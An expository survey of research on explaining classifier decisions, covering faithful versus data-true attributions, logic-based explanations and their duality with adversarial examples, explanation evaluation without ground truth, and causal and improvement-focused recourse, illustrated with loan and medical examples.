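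Chen and colleagues found another way to get this apparent advantage of being true to the data. They replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. The interventional ranking then did about as well as the observational one had done with the lasso, and fitting the model took seconds instead of six hours of calculation. This gives some support to the case for faithfulness, since the biologist could get useful results by changing the model and then explaining it faithfully.

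The observational version can also be useful to an auditor. For a model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, the observational version gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use. The interventional version would give race a zero in a lender's model that excluded race, even if the model could still depend on race through correlated features. Chen and colleagues still conclude that being true to the model is best for most explanations of AI systems. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial and calculates both versions.

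### Explanations and adversarial examples from the classifier alone

The most exact form of the view comes from logic. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation of a class as a set of feature values that guarantees that the classifier predicts that class, whatever values the other features take. A counterexample is a set of feature values that guarantees some other class. Both must be minimal, so that dropping any value destroys the guarantee.

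Suppose a lender approves applicants who have both a job and savings, or who have a guarantor. (This is the rule "x₁ and x₂, or x₃" from Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 paper, with names added.) A refusal has two explanations, "no savings, no guarantor" and "no job, no guarantor", and two counterexamples, "guarantor" and "job, savings". Each explanation conflicts with each counterexample on at least one feature, as the table shows.

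| Explanation of refusal | Conflict with "guarantor" | Conflict with "job, savings" |
|---|---|---|
| No savings, no guarantor | Guarantor | Savings |
| No job, no guarantor | Guarantor | Job |

Ignatiev and colleagues proved this duality in 2019. Every explanation of a class conflicts with every counterexample to it, because otherwise some input would match both and the classifier would have to give it two different classes. One can also calculate either list from the other, since the counterexamples are the minimal sets of values that conflict with every explanation, and vice versa.

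Taking the counterexample closest to a given input and filling in the remaining features from that input gives an adversarial example. An applicant with a job but no savings and no guarantor is one change away from both counterexamples, since she could find a guarantor or acquire savings. But approving her with a guarantor might be correct. Ignatiev and colleagues define an adversarial example as the closest input with a different predicted class, without reference to the true label, so their theorem connects explanations with counterfactuals but does not show which counterfactuals the classifier gets wrong.

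For a single applicant, the duality takes a simpler form that concerns features instead of values. Her values for savings and guarantor make the refusal certain, so these two features are sufficient for it. Changing either one alone can reverse it. Her job is neither in this sufficient set nor in any minimal set of features whose change can reverse the refusal. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the general result that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose change can reverse the decision.

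This gives defenders of faithfulness their best argument. Freiesleben's classifier rejects a person with €10,000 a year and no pets but approves the same person with 22 pets. Any set of features sufficient for the rejection must therefore include pets, because a set without them would also cover the person who was approved. A bank that explained the rejection by income alone, because pets seem irrelevant, would be falsely claiming that an income of €10,000 guarantees rejection.

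The argument depends on counting every possible input. If we count only plausible applicants, and none of them has both an income of €10,000 and 22 pets, then income may be sufficient after all. Ignatiev and colleagues noted in 2026 that other researchers have added such constraints, some of them learned from data. The duality for single decisions still holds under these constraints, but the classifier alone does not determine which inputs to exclude.

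Their new proposal is a counterfactual that covers more than one input. It specifies which features change, which must stay the same, and which can vary without undoing the new decision. The applicant with a job could learn that savings would get her the loan as long as she keeps the job, whether or not she finds a guarantor. This is more useful than a single changed input because other things in her life may change while she saves.

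An explanation can have a logical guarantee and still mean little to a person. In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on neural networks that distinguish 5s from 6s in black-and-white pictures, letting only a small patch of pixels vary. For one 5 with a patch of 20 pixels, they found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel that guaranteed the answer "5". The only counterexample made the whole patch white. No reader would give "this pixel is black" as the reason a digit is a 5. They used small patches because the number of explanations can grow exponentially, and whole pictures have too many to list. By 2026 Ignatiev and colleagues could calculate single explanations efficiently for neural networks and tree ensembles.

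### Judging explanations without an answer key

Most explainers offer no such guarantee, so someone has to check them. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that classifies a person as diabetic, and four common explainers that each explain this differently. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs at made-up points near the input, counts body mass index towards diabetes, while SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, counts it against.

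One could evaluate an explanation by comparing it with a correct one. Researchers also call this correct explanation "ground truth", although it is not a true label. Later sections cover tests in which the experimenters planted the correct explanation, but for ordinary classifiers nobody has it. Some evaluators therefore use a fixed answer for each input, such as the part of a picture that contains the object. An explanation that highlights the object then scores well even if the classifier used other pixels.

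*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) explains why judging explanations against a fixed answer is a problem when several classifiers make nearly the same predictions by different means. Suppose one lender's classifier relies on income and another's on race, and the two agree about almost every applicant. The same explanation would score best for both, so the scores wouldn't reveal that one of them relies on race.

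They propose three principles instead. Explanations should depend on the input ("local contextualization") and on the classifier ("model relativism"). Explanations of inputs that resemble real data should not depend on how the classifier behaves on inputs that don't ("on-manifold evaluation").

The AXE method tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the classifier's output. For each input, it takes the top n features and finds the k recorded inputs most similar on those features alone. It then checks whether the classes the classifier gave these neighbours match the class it gave the input. The score is the share of matches over the dataset. AXE never uses the true labels, so an explanation of an inaccurate classifier can get a perfect score.

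In one example, a classifier uses only the first of two unrelated features. An explanation that names the first feature scores about 1, because the neighbours all have the right class. An explanation that names the second scores about 0.5, which is chance level.

Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE on "fairwashing", in which someone builds a classifier to mislead explainers. The classifier uses race or gender to make decisions about real people but behaves differently on the made-up inputs that LIME and SHAP use, so these explainers pick out a harmless decoy feature instead. AXE scored the true explanation highest in all ten set-ups, which used data on credit and crime. The true explanations recovered at least 95% of the classifier's answers, and the decoys between 68% and 77%. Two older measures, based on how much the output changes when features are altered, failed in three and seven of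 the ten set-ups because they also rely on made-up inputs.

The ten out of ten result is impressive, but these classifiers used a single feature and the decoys were fairly poor substitutes for it. Correlated features would be harder for AXE. Suppose the lender from the earlier example approves everyone with an above-average income, and income and rent are normally distributed. Rent alone would recover about 80% of the decisions if its correlation with income were 0.8, and about 95% if it were 0.99, although the classifier never uses rent. AXE therefore partly measures what Chen and colleagues call being true to the data. It also doesn't measure whether a feature counts for or against a class, so it cannot settle the disagreement between LIME and SHAP over body mass index.

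The on-manifold principle also conflicts with the argument about pets. Pets are part of every sufficient reason for the rejection under the logical definition, but Rawal and colleagues' principle implies that an approval no real applicant would ever receive should not affect the explanation. Both sides want explanations to describe the classifier, but they disagree about which of its outputs an explanation should take into account. An auditor investigating discrimination against real applicants has good reason to follow Rawal and colleagues, since fairwashing works by drawing attention to inputs that never occur. An engineer looking for faults before strange inputs arrive needs to know that pets can affect the decision.

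### What a patient or a borrower can use

This view is unlikely to satisfy the physician in Laugel and colleagues' example. Acting on a faithful explanation, the physician might prescribe a drug that moves a patient's blood value into a region unsupported by any real cases. The drug would change the classifier's output but might not improve the patient's health.

The objection is strong in medicine because the patient cares about the output only as evidence of her health. A loan applicant wants the output itself. If she raises her income to €29,000 and the bank keeps its classifier, she gets the loan, whether or not an artifact is responsible. The loan may still be bad for her if people on that income tend to default.

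Explanations that faithfully report a classifier's artifacts are most useful to people who want to contest a decision. An applicant who learned that buying 22 pets would have got her the loan would have an excellent reason to demand that a human review her case, even though she shouldn't follow the explanation as advice. The law-school counterfactuals that changed students' race were also useless as advice, but they would have been good grounds for a complaint.

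Many artifacts, like the approval at €29,000, do not look odd, so even a bank that cares only about faithfulness should check its explanations against its data. It should then disclose the result instead of suppressing the explanation. It could tell the applicant that the classifier would have approved her at €29,000, that no recorded case supports this approval, and that the nearest approval supported by a recorded case is at €36,000. She could then ask why the bank refuses people who earn €33,000.

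## The view that the true label separates explanations from adversarial examples

Even if the lender admits that no recorded case supports approving people at €29,000, the applicant still does not know whether that approval would be a mistake. Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples differ from counterfactuals because the classifier must get an adversarial example wrong, but may get a counterfactual right or wrong. Other researchers think that the two are the same, or that they differ in purpose, in the distance used, or in what the changed features mean to people.

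### One object with two names

DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier assign it a different class. Wachter and colleagues write that, with the right choice of distance, the result is "a counterfactual by a different name". They see two differences in practice. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many pixels, while a useful explanation changes only a few features. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". This second difference matters to them because, in the philosophical theory they borrow, a counterfactual statement is about the closest possible world in which its "if" clause is true, and an image that could not occur does not describe a possible world.

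Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both differences. They point out that explainers and attackers solve the same problem, and that changing the distance d changes x′ but not the kind of problem. Nor does changing only a few features guarantee an explanation. Su and colleagues showed that changing a single pixel is usually enough to make an image classifier give at least one wrong class. Such a change is as sparse as possible, and people can see it, but it explains nothing. As for possible worlds, adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

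Browne and Swift argue that a counterfactual is an explanation if the features it changes mean something to the person who receives it. Income and race do, so a counterfactual that changes an applicant's race explains the decision, even though it also discredits it. The redness of one pixel does not, so it can't explain why a picture was classified as a building. They imagine a better explanation for images, in which a unit inside the network that responds to hubcaps would have had to be more active for the picture to be classified as a car. But researchers have found units that respond to cats, foxes and cars alike, so such explanations may often be unavailable.

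This accounts well for why the one-pixel change is useless as an explanation, but it does not help to identify mistakes. The loan applicant who falsely claims two more pets has changed a meaningful feature, yet Freiesleben counts her claim as an adversarial example.

### Purpose, presentation and type of data

Many researchers distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual examples by purpose. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025), for instance, describes adversarial examples as made to jeopardise a model and counterfactual examples as made to understand it. Freiesleben objects that a definition should not depend on anybody's intentions. An applicant might ask for a counterfactual to deceive the bank, and an engineer might run an attack to understand a classifier. The changed input could be the same in both cases.

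He has a similar reply to those who say that explanations point out a change while attacks hide it. He says this is a difference in how someone presents the input. He also doesn't think that the type of data separates explanations from attacks, although most work on counterfactuals uses tables and most work on attacks uses images. Ballet and colleagues made adversarial examples for tables by altering features that experts consider irrelevant, and other researchers have produced seemingly meaningful counterfactuals for images.

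### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben then asks us to imagine an image classifier that gives the correct class to every input that has one. This classifier still has counterfactuals. For a picture of a 3, one might be a similar-looking 9, which the classifier correctly classifies as a 9. But it has no adversarial examples, because no alteration can make it misclassify a picture. The two concepts must therefore differ, even if many inputs fall under both.

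The argument assumes that an adversarial example must be a mistake. Someone who uses the term for any closest input with a different class would say that the perfect classifier also has adversarial examples, but harmless ones. Freiesleben answers that nobody would call a correctly classified input adversarial, since an attacker couldn't exploit it. Browne and Swift partly support him. They introduce adversarial examples as altered inputs that make a network "inexplicably and confidently misclassify", but their formula for the search requires only a change of class, whether or not the new class is wrong.

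The example of the 9 is slightly too simple, however, because the classifier is perfect only on inputs with a true label and must also assign a class to scrawls that readers disagree about. The closest picture to a clear 3 that it calls a 9 would probably be one of these scrawls. The conclusion still holds, since the classifier cannot mislabel a scrawl that has no true label, but many of its counterfactuals would then be neither right nor wrong.

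### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben builds his definitions in steps. An alternative to x is any input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), and an ε-alternative is an alternative with d(x, x′) < ε. Then:

- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial is an ε-alternative with f(x′) ≠ y_true(x′), where y_true(x′) is the true label of x′.

Freiesleben defines a counterfactual explanation as a counterfactual presented in a way that a person can understand, and an adversarial example as the depiction of an adversarial. He therefore agrees with Browne and Swift that an explanation must be understandable, so their views are closer than they appear from the dispute.

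The lender from the earlier sections approves incomes from 2.9 to 3.1 and incomes of 3.6 or more, in tens of thousands of euros. It has correctly refused an applicant with an income of 2.6. The table applies the definitions with ε = 0.5.

| Changed income | Do people on it repay? | Counterfactual | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3.0 | No | No, 2.9 is closer | Yes |
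| 3.6 | Yes | No, 2.9 is closer | No |

Summaries of Freiesleben tend to miss the case in the third row. An income of 3.0 is adversarial if people with that income default, but it is not a counterfactual, because it is not the closest approved income. Altmeyer and colleagues, for example, report that Freiesleben treats adversarial examples as the counterfactuals that the classifier gets wrong.

Freiesleben insists that counterfactuals be as close as possible to the original input because a larger change may include features that made no difference. Suppose the closest approved input is a woman with a higher salary, but the explainer returns a man with that same salary. The applicant would conclude that her gender counted against her, although the higher salary alone would have been enough for approval. Attackers don't have this reason to keep the change small, and may even prefer to go further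 past the decision boundary, where inputs are more likely to fool other classifiers too. Freiesleben considers this difference less important than the one about mistakes.

Freiesleben's definition requires an adversarial to be an alternative, so it excludes mistakes on inputs close to a real one when the classifier's answer stays the same. For example, if someone turns a 3 into an 8 with a few strokes and the classifier still answers "3", the classifier is wrong, but the altered digit is not adversarial in this sense.

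### Why image searches mostly find mistakes

The search for x′ doesn't use a true label, yet on images it finds misclassified inputs so reliably that attackers hardly need to check. If every picture within a certain distance of a clear picture of a 3 still shows a 3, then the classifier must be wrong whenever it labels a picture within that distance as something else. Szegedy and colleagues changed the predicted class of digits with alterations that people could barely see, which are well within such a distance.

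To explain why the classifier changes its answer so close to a clear 3, Freiesleben points to the huge number of possible pictures and the large distances between training images of different classes. Because of these distances, an input close to x but in another class is likely to be in a part of the space where the classifier had no data and its answers are unreliable. He adds that the dangerous inputs there are mostly realistic pictures the classifier has not seen, since meaningless ones tend to be further from x.

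A loan application is different because a small change can alter the true label. If people begin to repay reliably at an income of €29,000, an applicant earning €28,000 is close to a real change in the label, and a classifier is right to change its answer at €29,000. Freiesleben also expects classifiers for tabular data to do better on unfamiliar inputs, partly because developers can build in background knowledge. Explainers for tabular data usually change few features, which leaves the relations among the others intact, and many keep the search close to the data. Laugel's finding that unjustified regions are common around loan applicants is a reason for some caution about these advantages.

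A better distance measure for images might make the search return fewer mistakes. Freiesleben leaves this open as an empirical question but is sceptical. Many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so they would be close under any sensible distance measure, and the search would still find them.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, agree with Browne and Swift that "possible worlds" cannot separate explanations from adversarial examples, because some adversarial images are perfectly realistic. But they argue that a suitable measure of distance can. They compare images by the internal activity of networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which matches human perception better than pixel values do. Their method draws a path from the original image to a real image of the target class, then pulls the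 end of the path back towards the original while keeping it in that class.

This is a reasonable answer to Freiesleben's doubt, because a long path through images that people see as different would not end at a near-copy of the original. However, the answer depends on more than the distance. The search begins at a dataset image that belongs to the target class, so it uses the kind of information that the original search left out.

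### When explainers and attacks give the same result

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far the outputs of particular explainers and attacks differ. They began with a classifier that calculates a score g(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weight of each feature, and approves anyone with a score above 0. Let s be the score that the search aims for, and m = s − g(x) the applicant's shortfall. Wachter and colleagues' search then minimises

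(g(x′) − s)² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

where λ now multiplies the distance. The solution is to change x by m·w/(λ + ‖w‖²). As λ approaches 0, this becomes m·w/‖w‖², a step straight towards the boundary that makes up the whole shortfall.

DeepFool changes x by −g(x)·w/‖w‖², which is the same step when s = 0. The Carlini–Wagner attack, another standard method, changes x by c·w, where c is the weight on changing the class. This is the same step when c = m/‖w‖². For example, suppose an applicant has a score of −5 and two features, income and savings, with weights 3 and 4. All three methods would raise her income by 0.6 units and her savings by 0.8, which adds 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 points.

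Pawelczyk and colleagues say that the methods coincide at λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), but they got this value because they dropped a factor of 1/λ in an appendix. With the factor restored, the methods still coincide, but as λ approaches 0. Wachter and colleagues approach this limit in practice when they keep raising the weight on the output.

For other settings, they prove an upper limit on the distance between the outputs. For Wachter and colleagues' search and the Carlini–Wagner attack it is

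‖(m/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. They have a similar limit for DeepFool, and conclude that outputs are more alike for applicants near the boundary, whose shortfall is small. But the limit can be very loose. For the applicant with a score of −5, with s = 0, λ = 1 and c = 0.2, it allows a distance of 24, while the two outputs are really about 0.04 apart.

They also compare C-CHVAE, Pawelczyk's earlier explainer, which searches near the data, with an attack called NAE (for "natural adversarial example"). Both use a network that turns short codes into realistic records, and both look for a code close to the applicant's own that leads to a different decision. If they use the same network and hold no features fixed, they solve the same problem. The distance between their outputs is at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from the applicant's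 code to the codes each method finds, and L is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a distance.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on three datasets: Adult (census records of 48,842 people and whether they earn over $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 criminal defendants), and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. All the measured distances in their plots stayed within the limits, and those for the gradient-based methods came closest to the limits on German Credit. This was guaranteed for logistic regression, where the limits are theorems. The neural networks, which they approximated by a linear score near each input, could have broken the limits, but the limits were loose enough to make the test fairly easy to pass.

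The rank correlations are more informative. They measure how similarly two methods rank the features by how much each method changes them, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table shows the average correlations for the neural networks on two datasets.

| Attack | Wachter's search, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult | Wachter's search, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
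| DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NAE | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Explainers' outputs agree most with those of attacks that search in the same way. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether this means that decision makers are "tricking their own models" when they issue counterfactual explanations. Their experiments cannot answer that, because they count whatever an attack returns as an adversarial example without checking whether the classifier is wrong about it. Freiesleben could accept all their results, because on his view a bank's counterfactual exposes a mistake by the classifier only if the hypothetical applicant it describes should not get the loan.

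### Inputs that are neither right nor wrong

This definition requires x′ to have a true label, and Freiesleben accepts that inputs without one cannot be adversarial. An applicant with minus three pets whom the lender approves is therefore not an adversarial example, and neither is a picture of pure static that a classifier confidently labels "5". These are some of the strangest answers a classifier gives, and an engineer would want to know about them, but they don't count as mistakes under this definition.

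Browne and Swift distinguish predictions, which we can check against the world, from decisions that themselves settle what happens, such as granting a loan or bail. For such decisions, they write, "there is no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". If they are right, no loan classifier can have adversarial examples in Freiesleben's sense. That seems too strong where the bank wants to predict repayment, since borrowers do repay or default. But nobody has observed the hypothetical applicant at €29,000, so her true label would still be hard to establish.

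Freiesleben's claim that an attacker cannot exploit a correctly classified input is also doubtful for loans. An applicant who earns €26,000 could falsely state an income of €38,000. The classifier would approve her, and it would be right about people who really earn €38,000, but the bank would still have been deceived. One can reply that this is ordinary lying and that the classifier did nothing wrong. That reply is consistent with the definition, but it implies that some successful deceptions with a changed input are not adversarial examples.

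Freiesleben considers the lack of a formal account of mistakes a general weakness of research on adversarial examples, and concedes that true labels are often expensive or unknown. He suggests that one might instead call a change adversarial if it alters the decision through features that have no causal effect on the outcome, as the two extra pets would. This definition would not require the true label of every changed input, but someone would have to know which features matter, and he doubts that causal models suit individual pixels.

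### How recent papers use the terms

Altmeyer and colleagues explicitly depart from Freiesleben. During training, they count an unfinished counterfactual as an adversarial example if every feature has changed by less than ε, and they use the most altered version that meets this condition. They base this on Szegedy and colleagues' description of adversarial changes as imperceptible. They do not require the classifier's prediction to change.

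Their method still uses ground truth, because it trains the classifier to give these altered inputs the original input's label. This makes sense only if a change under the cap doesn't change the true label. That is usually a safe assumption for a digit, but for a loan applicant near the income at which people begin to repay, even a small change might alter the correct answer, and a fixed cap doesn't account for this.

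Most other recent papers also distinguish explanations from adversarial examples by what people can see or understand. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe adversarial examples as imperceptible pixel changes that greatly alter a prediction. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) contrasts imperceptible noise with meaningful change. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the same attack produces visible changes when used on networks trained to resist attacks, and the paper then calls the results counterfactual explanations.

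*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Freiesleben's usage. It studies neural networks that classify people or documents by their links to others. It describes the goal of an attack as making the network misclassify its target, and the goal of a counterfactual explanation as changing the prediction, but it uses attacks to find explanations. In one example, a loan requires an income above 5 and more than three connections, and the network rejects Alice's application because she has an income of 6 and only three connections. Explainers that only remove links cannot find a change that gets her approved, but adding a link, as attacks often do, gets her the loan. That approval is correct under the dataset's rule, so Freiesleben would call the result a counterfactual and not an adversarial example, although the idea came from an attack.

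Among these papers from 2025 and 2026, the usage based on visibility or meaning is more common. The choice of definition rarely matters for images, because a change that nobody can see almost never alters what the picture shows, but it matters a good deal for loans. A rise of €3,000 is neither imperceptible nor meaningless, so under a definition based on visibility or meaning, the counterfactual at €29,000 would count as an explanation even if everyone on that income defaulted.

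## The view that advice to people needs knowledge of causes

Suppose that everyone on €29,000 repays, so the lender's classifier is right to approve them. The applicant on €26,000 would not necessarily become a better borrower by earning €3,000 more, because people on €29,000 may repay for another reason, such as having steady jobs. On the causal view, an explanation used to guide action should be judged by whether making the change would alter the real outcome. Labelled data alone are not enough to determine this, because they record only which features and outcomes occur together.

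### Claims about the classifier and claims about the world

Freiesleben distinguishes explanations at the model level, which describe changes to the input that change the classifier's prediction, from explanations at the real-world level, which describe changes that alter the outcome itself. For example, the applicant who falsely claimed two pets changed the classifier's decision but not her likelihood of repaying.

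Even an applicant who really makes the changes described in a counterfactual may not get the result it describes. Freiesleben imagines a bank telling an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. If she takes five years to make these changes, the classifier may then reject her because of her age. The counterfactual changed only two entries on the form, but in life people often can't change some entries without changing others.

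### The same data from two different worlds

Suppose that half of a bank's past borrowers kept a written household budget. Of those who did, 80% repaid, and of those who did not, 20% repaid. Out of 100 borrowers, the records show:

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 40 | 10 |
| No budget | 10 | 40 |

In one possible world, keeping a budget causes people to repay, and no third factor influences both (there is no confounding). If everyone there kept a budget, 80% would repay.

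In another possible world, reliability makes people more likely both to keep a budget and to repay. Half of the borrowers are reliable and will repay whatever happens, and 80% of them keep a budget, compared with 20% of the others. The records are identical, with 40 budget-keepers among the 50 who repaid and 10 among the 50 who defaulted. But if the bank got everyone to keep a budget, the repayment rate would stay at 50%.

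In either world, a classifier trained on these records will approve people with budgets and be right 80% of the time. A refused applicant will also get the same counterfactual explanation in both, that she would have got the loan if she had kept a budget. Laugel and colleagues would count this counterfactual as justified, since the records contain borrowers with budgets who repaid. It is also plausible, and the classifier is right about most people who fit it. But these checks can't show whether starting a budget would help her, and adding more records of the same kind wouldn't change that.

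The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges such questions on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs, which König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, apply to advice for rejected applicants. The lowest rung is association: how many people with budgets repay? The next is intervention: how many would repay if the bank made everyone keep one? The highest is the individual counterfactual: would this borrower, who defaulted without a budget, have repaid with one? (Here "counterfactual" refers to what would have happened to a person, not to a changed input.)

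The bank can answer the first question with labelled data and the second with a randomised trial. If it assigned budgets to a random half of its borrowers, 80% of that half and 20% of the other half would repay in the first world, while 50% of each half would repay in the second world.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

Even in the first world, and even after a perfect trial, the bank could not fully answer the third question. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the limits on what it could know. Every borrower belongs to one of four types:

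- a: repays with or without a budget
- b: repays only with a budget
- c: repays only without a budget
- d: defaults either way

Let the letters also stand for the shares of these types. The trial shows that a + b = 0.8 and a + c = 0.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = 0.6 + c. Since c is a share, the second equation limits it to between 0 and 0.2, so b lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Here b is the joint probability that a borrower would repay with a budget and default without one.

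The borrower in question had no budget and defaulted, so she is of type b or d, which together make up 80% of borrowers. The chance that a budget would have made her repay is therefore b/0.8, which lies between 0.6/0.8 = 75% and 0.8/0.8 = 100%. The two extremes look like this:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets harm nobody | 20% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Budgets harm as many as possible | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

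Both rows produce the same trial results, and a larger trial would not help, because nobody can observe the same borrower both with and without a budget. If the bank can assume that a budget never causes a default by someone who would otherwise have repaid, c is zero and the answer is exactly 75%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is reasonable for budgets but less so for a second job, which might help one borrower repay but make another too ill to do so.

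Knowing more about the borrowers can also narrow the range. Suppose half of them have steady jobs. In that half, 100% repay with a budget and 40% without. In the other half, 60% repay with a budget and nobody does without. The overall rates are still 80% and 20%. Nobody with a steady job defaults with a budget, and nobody in the other half repays without one, so budgets cannot have harmed anyone in either half. It follows that exactly 75% of defaulters without a budget would have repaid with one, including all of those with steady jobs and 60% of the others.

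Real data are rarely this informative. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a study in which Kuroki and Cai calculated limits on the share of 192 breast-cancer patients for whom the treatment decided the outcome. Dividing the patients into groups lowered the upper limit from 23.7% to 16.8%, but the lower limit stayed at zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causes to tighten such limits.

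### Recourse through actions

Recourse is advice on what a person could change to obtain a better decision. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object that counterfactual explanations describe the situation a person needs to be in but not how to get into it. They propose searching for the action that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest input, and working out what else that action would change.

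For this, the paper uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature results from its causes and from a term, U, that differs from person to person and covers everything the model leaves out. In the paper's example, a classifier approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 totals only $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would give a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 as enough for approval.

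But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + U. Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of a pay rise in three steps:

1. Find the applicant's own remainder: U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, for example $85,000.
3. Work out the new balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a rise of $10,000 is enough, rather than the $25,000 given by the ordinary explanation.

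Advice can also fail because changing one feature changes others. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who want a better rice harvest and learn that a classifier would predict one if their paddy were at a higher altitude and nothing else changed. But temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the prediction for a higher paddy may be no better. They prove that, in general, changing only the features a counterfactual names produces that counterfactual only if those features do not affect any others.

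Another test of the causal method used the German Credit data. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, the ordinary counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The causal method suggested waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 rejected people, the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

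Karimi and colleagues had proved that their advice cannot require more effort if the causal model is right, and they judged both kinds of advice by that same model, whose equations they had fitted to the data by linear regression. Their advice therefore could not have come out worse. The percentages also depend on how one measures effort. They divided each change by the range of the feature, which makes a $10,000 pay rise count as about half as much effort as saving an extra $5,000, and many applicants would disagree with that.

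More importantly, the search for this kind of recourse still looks for actions that would get the classifier to approve the applicant, without checking whether they would make the applicant more likely to repay.

### Advice that improves the outcome

König and colleagues distinguish acceptance, which is a more favorable prediction, from improvement, which is a better real outcome. They use the term "gaming" for acceptance without improvement. In their example, a hospital uses a classifier to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, which might change the prediction but would not cure an infection. Vaccination would lower the risk of infection.

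Their method, improvement-focused causal recourse, looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(good outcome after the action | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

where x is the person's current features and γ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Ordinary causal recourse has "approval" in place of "good outcome". The notation do(a), which comes from Pearl, means that somebody carries out the action, as opposed to our merely finding people who already have the feature. In the budget example, P(repay | budget) is 80% in both worlds, but P(repay | do(budget)) is 80% in the first and 50% in the second.

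One version of the method calculates this probability for the individual and needs the full equations. The other calculates an average for people who share all the features that the action leaves unchanged. It needs only the causal graph (a diagram of which features affect which) and an assurance that no hidden factor influences several features.

If the classifier's scores are accurate after the action, improvement also brings acceptance. The average score then equals γ. Accepted people score at most 1, and rejected people score at most the decision threshold t. If η is the share accepted, γ can be at most η + (1 − η)t, and so

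η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of the people who follow the advice will be accepted.

König and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people, for whom they could calculate the true effect of every action. In one setting, an employer looks for senior programmers. Degrees and experience cause skill, and skill causes activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In a more abstract setting, every feature is a cause of the outcome. The table gives results for the individual versions with a 95% target. "Refitted" refers to other classifiers trained on the same data.

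| Setting and method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by refitted classifiers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programmers, causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programmers, improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| All causes, counterfactual explanation | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| All causes, causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
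| All causes, improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |

The zeros for programmers reflect the costs that König and colleagues chose. They set the cost of an extra code contribution at 0.0001 and of a further step in education or experience at 5, so the first two methods always recommended polishing the GitHub profile. The experiment shows what happens when gaming the classifier is easy, but it doesn't measure how often this is the case in practice.

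The result in the abstract setting is more surprising. Gaming is impossible there, yet fewer than half of the people who followed a counterfactual explanation improved. The search for a counterfactual stops just past the decision boundary, where the chance of a good outcome is only about 50%. Knowing that a feature is a cause is therefore not enough, because the advice must also recommend a large enough change.

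König and colleagues write that refitted classifiers are unlikely to accept people who follow advice aimed only at acceptance. That overstates their results, since the refitted classifiers accepted most of the people who had followed such advice, and nearly all of them in a simulation based on Covid screening.

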